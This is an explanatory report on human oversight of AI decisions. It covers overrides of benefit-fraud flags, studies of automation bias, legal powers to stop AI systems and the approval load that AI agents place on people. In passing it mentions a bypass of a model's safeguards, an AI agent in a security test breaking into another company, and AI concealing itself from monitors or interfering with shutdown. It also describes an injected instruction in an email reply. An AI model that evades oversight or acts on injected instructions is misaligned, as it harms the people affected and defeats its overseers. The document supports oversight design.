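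Both methods can fail when a model is confidently wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with increasing amounts of simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, which a person would have noticed at a glance, the models' average accuracy fell to 15%, but their confidence stayed so high that a confidence cut-off handed almost no images over to a person.

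The man with two wages is in the same position. The model would classify two wages in a calendar month as a very clear overpayment, so it would suspend his payment with high confidence and refer someone else's file to the caseworkers instead of his. A model's confidence cannot drop because of a broken leg if its data would be the same whether or not the leg was broken. The agency would still need to let claimants trigger a review and to check some high-confidence flags at random.

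Reviewers may prefer to concentrate on difficult cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier concentrating on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the system tended to get wrong.

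### Patterns across cases

Some grounds for intervening can't be seen in any single file. Suppose that 30% of flags are wrong overall, but 45% are wrong for disabled claimants. Ten caseworkers each review 200 flagged files a month, 20 of them for disabled claimants. At the overall rate, a caseworker would expect six wrong flags among those 20, but she finds nine. Chance alone would produce nine or more about one time in nine, so she has little reason to raise an alarm. Across the agency, 90 of the 200 flags on disabled claimants are wrong instead of the expected 60, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 months.

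So all ten caseworkers could do their jobs perfectly without any of them discovering the problem. Sales similarly argues that bias in opaque systems may be very hard to detect until they have made many decisions. Gaube and colleagues accordingly make group fairness the responsibility of people who monitor aggregate data over days or weeks.

The agency needs to set a trigger for this in advance. The trigger might require the manager to investigate whenever the share of wrong flags in any group of at least 200 exceeds the overall share by ten percentage points. The manager would have to choose which measure of fairness to watch, since the main ones conflict, and some require data on people the model never flagged. A trigger that is too sensitive would waste time. If the agency compared 20 groups each month and investigated every gap large enough to occur by chance only one time in 20, it would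 open about one pointless investigation a month.

Caseworkers' overrides are a risky source for these figures. If caseworkers were less likely to believe disabled claimants' explanations, they would clear fewer of those claimants' flags, and the model would look fairer than it was. Results from the random sample that the agency investigates thoroughly would be more reliable.

Once the manager has confirmed a pattern, it affects individual cases too. Under the cost calculation, an error rate of 45% is high enough to justify cancelling every flag on a disabled claimant, even those that no caseworker doubts. But that would treat claimants differently because of their disability, and many of them really were overpaid. Depending on the country, equality law might allow this as a temporary correction or forbid it as discrimination. The manager could avoid that dispute by halting all flags that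 rely on the faulty pattern, whoever they concern, until the provider finds out why the model makes more mistakes about disabled people.

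## Do people with the power to override use it well?

The cost calculation for the benefits agency assumed that caseworkers doubt 60% of wrong flags and only 10% of right ones. Many experiments have tested how well people tell a system's wrong outputs from its right ones, and in several the reviewers did much worse than the calculation assumed.

### Hiring and lending

One of the largest experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As a stand-in for a job, the applicants added up short rows of numbers for five minutes. They also decided how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well, including a "generic" version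 that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" version that used neither attribute.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if the people they picked did more sums or repaid more. About a third of them worked without AI, a third saw the fair model's recommendations and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told those who saw recommendations which kind of model they had.

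The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when a model strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bankers who saw the generic model's advice picked applicants who repaid 110 points on average. If they had always followed the advice, the average would have been 120. Bankers without AI averaged 109, no better than choosing at random.

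The advice still affected who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair model removed that tendency, and the generic model pushed choices towards men. The report's summary calls this a bias against women, but its detailed results describe only a smaller bias against men. The generic model also reduced Italians' chances, while German professionals still favoured Germans when they used the fair model. The professionals rated the two models as equally fair, although they knew that one took gender and nationality into account.

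Adding up numbers does not represent a real job well, and the professionals saw only six facts about each applicant. The researchers also did not test their models on separate data, so the gain from following the AI might be smaller with new applicants. But the choices had real financial consequences, and the people making them did this kind of work for a living.

### Why the override rate is not enough

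Researchers first noticed automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, in aviation. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that would have improved their decisions. In early experiments, people avoided using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still forecast better than the human alternative. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, concludes that the professionals in its experiment showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

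The override rate does not reveal either problem. Suppose two caseworkers at the benefits agency each review 200 flags, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags cleared | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Right flags cleared | 2 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes after review | 4 | 36 |

If the agency suspended all 200 payments without review, it would make 20 mistakes. Caseworker A prevents most of them, while B nearly doubles the number. B shows both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because she accepts 18 wrong flags and rejects 18 right ones. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the two caseworkers equally good. For the same reason, the Polish counsellors' low override rate, one profile in 170, does not by itself show that they were careless.

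Setting a target for overrides would not help, because B would meet it as easily as A. The agency needs to know which flags were wrong and what each caseworker thought before she saw the model's answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording a clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both harmful and helpful changes. It describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% accurate afterwards. Those averages could mean that hardly anyone changed their mind, or that good and bad changes nearly cancelled out.

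### A heart-sound classifier that fails

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a reliable system starts to fail. Their 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI system. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

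The AI's answers were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half had to classify each sound first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Requiring people to answer first is a "cognitive forcing" technique, meant to keep them thinking for themselves.

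Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone, so their overrides did more harm than good. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. The initial answers of the group that answered first stayed about as accurate throughout, so the sounds had not become harder.

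Answering first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. In the last block, participants who answered first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% in the other group. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves more than the AI, since confidence in their initial answers fell faster than their trust in the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, while 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

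Whether the participants counted as good overseers depends on what they are compared with. In the last three blocks, participants overseeing the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than participants working without it. The first comparison matters to a hospital that already relies on the AI, and the second to a patient who would otherwise have seen an unaided doctor.

Few real systems would fail as completely as this one, and a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient or ask about symptoms. The trial had 24 people in each group and ten recordings in each block, so the gap between 52% and 65% is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but there was no evidence that it helps.

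### Experts who follow and experts who refuse

Experience offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

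Other experts seem to ignore good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read heart scans with and without AI. One performed poorly without AI and no better with it. The other four improved from 0.866 to 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers left out the fifth cardiologist after seeing the results, which makes the AI's benefit look larger. They could only infer that this cardiologist failed to improve because of resistance to change.

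In a field experiment with far more decisions, a more favourable algorithmic score did not, on average, meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission to a selective American university. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,545 applications from the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers had built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and they randomly chose which model's score an officer saw.

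This result is reassuring for applicants, whose places did not depend on which of two models the university used. It is weaker evidence that the officers used their discretion well. Nobody can check whether they admitted the right people, because a university weighs many aims that have no single correct balance. The result would also look the same if officers had ignored the scores.

According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, University of Washington researchers asked 528 Americans to screen applicants for 16 kinds of job in a simulated hiring task, using simulated AI recommendations. The participants' choices mirrored the AI's racial bias, even when that bias was moderate.

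### Why the results differ

People seem to override best when they have relevant information that the model lacks. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores the risk that a child will later be removed from home. A technical fault had made the tool display some wrong scores. Lee and colleagues recount that hotline workers were less likely to follow these scores, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. The workers also had the caller's report, which the tool didn't have. Cheng and colleagues later found that workers in the same county narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases they investigated. The gap was 9% with the workers' decisions and would have been 20% with the algorithm alone.

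American judges have a more mixed record. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's advice on releasing defendants before trial. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest, only about six judges, did better. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, reports that the better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. They may have been better at spotting relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

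Extra information can also allow prejudice to affect decisions. A bail reform in Kentucky set recommended outcomes based on risk scores. Albright found that judges overrode these recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals the same facts as the model. The professionals could disagree with it only about how to weigh those facts, which is the weakest ground for an override. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence about how well a caseworker would use an override when she has a bank statement the model hasn't seen.

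Some errors are also easier to see than others. A low risk score looks wrong to a hotline worker who has just heard a caller describe a badly injured child. A misclassified heart sound is harder to catch, because the only sign of the error is a faint murmur that the listener may not be sure they heard. The error in the case of the man with two wages is easy to see, because anyone who opens his file can read the date on his bank statement.

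People can't learn when to trust a system if they never find out whether they or the system was right. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's. Judges never learn whether a defendant they detained would have returned to court. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Telling people its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Showing them how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The heart-sound participants had only overall figures such as the 96%. Telling a caseworker at the benefits agency that half of all flags in months with an early payday had proved wrong would probably help more than giving the model's average accuracy.

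Some of the evidence for automation bias may come from people who had little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who try to finish many tasks quickly and have no stake in the result. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, although the mammogram experiment is a clear exception.

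The incentives in real jobs don't always favour the right answer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. The bankers and recruiters in the European interviews said they would generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

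How well people use an override also depends on whether they are better at the task than the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since, so more reviewers are now probably checking a system that outperforms them.

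### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that laws should stop relying on this kind of review. He examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and documents about particular risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

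Green argues that none of these approaches gives people reliable protection. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and he cites evidence that they usually don't. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Under policies that require meaningful involvement, reviewers are supposed to understand the algorithm and not depend on it. But explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

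Green traces the problem to what the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. A government typically buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

If people can't do the checking, requiring it also makes a doubtful system look safe. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it must not change any sentence, and needs to be accurate and fair if it does. The court's appeal to discretion let it avoid deciding whether COMPAS met that standard.

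Oversight can also move blame to the people with the least control over the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, who had been careless but had not chosen the system. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

This is why Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm and win democratic approval before using it. They would have to provide evidence that its oversight works and that the algorithm improves on the decisions officials make without it. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated basic rights or was untrustworthy.

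The benefits agency could produce some of this evidence fairly cheaply. It could take 200 flags that investigators had already resolved, mix them unmarked into the caseworkers' usual files, and count how many of the wrong flags and how many of the right ones the caseworkers cleared. If most caseworkers performed like caseworker B, the agency would have to change the review or give up the plan.

### Replies to Green

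The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions the Allegheny hotline but gives it little weight against the studies of judges and police. In the later admissions experiment, experts also did not simply defer to a score. These results suggest that oversight can work in some offices, though they don't show that it generally does. A law might therefore reasonably require an agency to find out whether oversight works in its own office, which is close to what Green proposes.

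Imperfect reviewers may also be worth having as insurance. The heart-sound participants got 58% of the last ten recordings right, while the AI got none right. Green would answer that a system this bad should not be in use. But an agency can approve a system that works and later breaks, perhaps because an employer changes its payroll software, and no justification written beforehand would prevent that. Someone has to be able to catch the resulting errors, even if they miss many of them.

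Another reply is that officials working alone seldom have to prove their accuracy. In the European experiment, professionals without AI chose no better than chance. If only new systems need proof, an agency may keep a bad procedure because nobody has measured it. Green's demand for a comparison with unaided officials partly meets this point, since the agency would have to measure the old procedure as well as the new system.

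The most important reply is that accuracy is only one reason for review. Crootof and colleagues list other roles, including respecting dignity, which a caseworker can do by hearing a claimant out even if she then confirms the suspension. None of these experiments measured the value of such a hearing. Green himself accepts that decisions calling for ethical judgement about an individual require a person.

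This reply supports having a caseworker, but not telling the public that she makes a faulty model safe. An agency that wants her mainly to listen should give her time for that and find another way to catch errors. For the hearing to be more than a formality, the agency would also have to let what she hears affect the decision.

### What the evidence supports in an authority rule

The evidence is strongest on who should have the power to override. A rule should give it to someone who can see, before the decision takes effect, relevant information that the model lacks. But this evidence comes mostly from observing existing workplaces, and none of the studies randomly assigned the power to different kinds of people, so the Allegheny workers may have done well partly because they were unusually skilled or well managed.

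There is also a good case for making someone other than the individual reviewer responsible for noticing when a system starts to fail. Most participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice when the system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers could detect such changes with tools that track many cases at once. Their trial shows a need for such tools, but it did not test whether they would work.

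The evidence also supports checking both the outputs people accept and those they override. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides and monitoring outcomes after human intervention, because people can make unfair decisions even when the model they use is fair.

There is less evidence on what the grounds for an override should be. Professionals in the European interviews asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, but the experiment did not test whether written grounds would improve their choices. Showing reviewers how the model performed on similar cases is promising, based on one experiment with 272 people.

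It is uncertain whether requiring reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's answer helps. Green cites earlier experiments in which it did, but the heart-sound trial found no benefit. An agency should try the requirement on its own staff before making it a rule. The benefit of training is also uncertain. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public, suggests that training may have made the cadets better at judging when to rely on AI, but did not test that explanation. The hotline workers overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, but without a comparison group, nobody knows whether needing approval stopped bad overrides or discouraged good ones.

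None of the experiments described here varied what happens when nobody acts, how many days a reviewer has, or whether she is protected if a reasonable override turns out to be wrong. An agency could test these features, but would find it hard to justify giving some claimants a rule it believed to be worse. Lee and colleagues avoided that difficulty by comparing two models that were about equally accurate. The benefits agency could likewise compare two review windows it considered equally defensible, such as 14 and 18 working days, and count the wrongful suspensions and missed overpayments that resulted from each.

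## Who can stop a whole system or an AI agent at work?

A doctor who noticed that the heart-sound classifier was failing could have rejected its answers one at a time, but someone would have had to stop the whole system to keep it from misleading everyone else who relied on it.

Stopping a whole system requires clearer authority than overriding a single decision, because a stop affects people whose cases nobody has looked at. Assigning that authority is even harder for an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps using tools such as databases, email and payment services. Several companies may run different parts of one agent, and each can switch off only its own part.

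### Four questions about a stop

In *The Law of Stop*, legal scholar Oren Perez argues that lawmakers pay too much attention to stop buttons. An effective stop also depends on what people can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence is enough to trigger it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Authority and evidence correspond, respectively, to the actor and basis of an authority rule. Knowledge is a separate question because the person who sees the danger is often not the person authorized to stop the machine.

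Perez compares AI agents with three older technologies for which engineers and lawmakers have worked out answers.

| | What people can interrupt | Who may do it | What triggers it | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A danger that people can see | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Readings past a limit set in advance | Certified experts' and officials' |
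| Railway | One train, allowing for the trains around it | Passengers raise the alarm, and drivers and controllers respond | Events listed in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agent | Parts of the system, none of which halts the whole | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

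Giving everyone the power to stop a system does not ensure that anyone will use it, as both the record of stop-work authority on oil rigs and an escalator accident near Boston show. In February 2026 an escalator at a station there caught a man's clothing, and riders walked past him for more than 20 minutes without using the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

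A chemical plant cannot give everyone a stop button, because cutting the power during a reaction may cause an explosion or a leak. Instead, trained operators shut it down in a fixed sequence. After a refinery fire in 2012, California gave any refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. Workers' knowledge can then inform the decision without their having to judge whether stopping is safe.

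Passengers on a modern train have a similar role. If someone pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides where to stop. At Holland Park in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track after seeing no response.

A halted machine can also be more dangerous than a running one. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, relying partly on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Stopping software partway through a task can be dangerous too. If someone halted an agent halfway through the benefits agency's monthly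 run, it might already have suspended 1,000 payments without sending the letters that tell claimants how to object.

### Why harmful systems keep running

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents. Perez removed those in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

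In 972 of the cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing it afterwards did not count, so Perez lists no stop for a shopping mall that withdrew its security robots days after one ran into a child. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies withdrawing their own systems, 58 from orders by government bodies, 41 from court orders, and 34 from platforms or cloud providers cutting systems off. Only 32 came from built-in technical cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch.

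Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 incidents, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but did not exist. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. The 506 include the COMPAS risk scores, which courts could have done without at any time but no institution had the job of suspending. The 126 include a 2016 crash in which a Tesla drove under a lorry, because the car had no technology that could recognise the hazard and brake.

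The pattern reverses for physical harm. Authority was missing in 92% of cases of economic harm and 83% of cases of informational harm, such as defamation, but in only 20% of cases of physical harm. It was also missing in 87% of cases involving systems with no autonomy, but in only 14% of those involving agents. However, the figure for agents is based on 35 incidents, most involving vehicles or robots. Only six of the 30 technical gaps concerned software agents, so the study provides little evidence about an agent that handles files in an office.

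The coding is also uncertain. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed in advance, and personally decided those about agents and physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five. Because people seldom report a harm that someone quietly prevented, the 80% of incidents without a stop can't be read as a failure rate for stops in general.

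One coding rule could change the main result. Perez counted deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spread through platforms as a legal gap because the main thing missing was a legal duty to deal with it. But according to the coding rules, nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which makes the gap look technical. If 190 of the 506 legal gaps were recoded as technical, the two totals would be equal, and 236 of the 506 involve informational harm, the category that includes much of this content. The claim that law is the main obstacle is therefore fragile. The finding about physical harm doesn't depend on this rule.

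### Laws that let someone order a halt

Perez also surveyed forty statutes, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements to stop a system, or to be able to stop it, in only seven. Three of these apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act with its stop button, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The other four apply to a service or a licence. In California, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one that is running.

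Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility for stopping a system most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to act. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have at least a year to comply, but the authorities can ask for a suspension during that time if they determine that a system risks causing serious harm.

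In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could lawfully order the use of a function that was never built. A newer Korean law on AI funds research into how the function might work. Because any agency may act, officials could also lose time working out which agency should.

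In the United States, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend one account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures in proportion to the danger. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

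Under the bill, an incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and a system's pursuit of a goal its developer did not intend. Perez correctly objects that the Secretary could act only after an incident, but most of the listed incidents require no injury or loss, so an order could still come before anyone was hurt.

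The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that Lieu and Moran announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent undergoing a security test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill might therefore not cover the incident that made it seem urgent. A court would have to decide whether an agent that has reached another company's computers is still taking part in a test.

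| | Status | Actor | Basis | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident, or a risk of serious harm from an older system | Suspension, recall or reassessment |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse |
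| US, AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident outside testing | Anything from suspending one account to full shutdown |

The American bill has the most complete provisions for what happens after an order. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then check. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

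None of the three sets out when a halted system may run again. Aviation regulators routinely set conditions for this. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs that each aircraft needed before flying again. Without such conditions, a company has to guess what to fix, and officials may find it easier to leave the order in place than to take responsibility for ending it.

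Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) on his website. The bill was still with a House subcommittee in early October and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had already caused a halt in June 2026 without any such law. Anthropic had released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign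 employees.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was about foreigners, but it also cut off Americans, including people who were using Mythos to defend computer networks.

*The Law of Stop* recounts that the two sides disagreed about most of the rest. The government cited national-security authorities and used an export-control directive, a tool for keeping sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. It pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but published neither the directive nor any specific finding about the danger. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear,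 and grounded in technical facts".

The government had good reasons to act early and withhold details. If a model can help people break into computers, proof of harm would come only after a successful attack, and publishing the details of a bypass could teach others to use it. But secrecy prevented anyone outside the government from judging whether the danger justified the order. A court or an independent expert could have examined the evidence in private.

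Anthropic probably knew the model better than anyone, but it also stood to lose most from the withdrawal, which is a reason not to let it decide alone. The people who relied on the models had no formal say. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the bypass, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Both sides could cite that outcome in their favour, because the flaw did need repair but was narrow enough to fix in under three weeks.

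The proposed Kill Switch Act might not have helped the government, because the incidents it lists do not clearly include a user bypassing a safeguard. If the Act had applied, the Secretary could have ordered Anthropic to suspend a pattern of use instead of suspending access by nationality. That order would have targeted the danger more closely and might not have affected most users.

### Approving every action

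Withdrawing a model from everyone is far too drastic a way to stop one agent from emailing the wrong employer. Many agent products therefore pause before certain actions and ask the user to approve them. This makes the user a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, and seems to offer the closest possible control.

The difficulty is the number of requests. Suppose the benefits agency gives each caseworker an agent that looks up records, writes to employers and updates files. If the agent takes 40 actions on each of 15 files a day, the caseworker has 600 actions to approve. Even if she did nothing else for seven and a half hours, she would have only 45 seconds for each.

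Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why users' attention fails under this load. The user has to get her own work done and also check the agent that is doing it. To judge one request, she has to remember the plan, what the agent has done so far and what might follow from this step. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so she learns to approve them quickly and by habit. People do not easily switch from that habit to careful analysis when an unusual request appears, especially if it looks like the others.

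The effect may grow with time, because a caseworker who lets the agent investigate every flag gets less practice and may become worse at noticing its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating people out of the overseer's role, and procedures that preserve their skills. To preserve those skills, the agency could have each caseworker handle a few files without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues based these recommendations on earlier research and did not test them, so the agency would have to find out how many files are enough.

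*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that submissions to the US government from Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Microsoft argued for sending reviewers only uncertain or high-impact actions. Approval requests multiply when several agents are at work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any failure reveals it.

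Asking a reviewer to check fewer actions can therefore be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and models what happens as she tires. Routine requests leave her less attention for a dangerous one, so a safeguard that sends her 500 actions a day can do worse than one that sends five.

The caseworker's 600 actions show how this could happen. Suppose five of them are harmful and she has an hour to check them. If she looks at all 600, she has six seconds for each and might catch one of the five. If software picks out 20 for her, she has three minutes for each. Even if the software misses one of the harmful actions and she catches only 90% of the others, she stops 3.6 on average. To do as well with all 600, she would have to catch 72% of the harmful actions at six seconds each. These numbers are invented, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* also relies on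 modelling, not on experiments with people. The result depends on how well the software chooses, because she cannot stop an action she never sees.

The Singapore Consensus also lists reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out, flagging irreversible actions, and letting people redirect an agent mid-task. Reviewing one plan takes much less attention than approving 40 actions. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An agent can depart from its plan, so approving the plan gives people control only if something keeps the agent within it.

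### Permissions that people can withdraw

Permissions can limit what an AI agent does. An agent consists of a model, which generates requests such as "send this email", and ordinary software that carries them out. The software needs passwords or digital keys to use the email account, so whoever controls them can set that limit regardless of the model's requests.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers through which authority passes in turn: the human user, the deployer, the main agent, any sub-agents it gives work to, and the tool. Each layer should pass on no more authority than it received. The agency may forbid something a caseworker asks for, and the caseworker may have no right to open a file that the agency's own software could reach. A single password with broad access hides these differences, because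 the tool checks only that the password is valid.

Their remedy is to check permission each time the agent tries to use a tool. Separate software, called a policy enforcement point, compares the request with what the user delegated and either allows or refuses it. Suppose the caseworker asks an agent to find out whether the man with two wages was overpaid. She lets it read his wage records and write to his employer until five o'clock, but not open other people's files or suspend anything. If the agent hands the letter to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives permission only to write to that employer. If the employer's reply contains an instruction to change the man's bank details, the software refuses the change because she never delegated that action.

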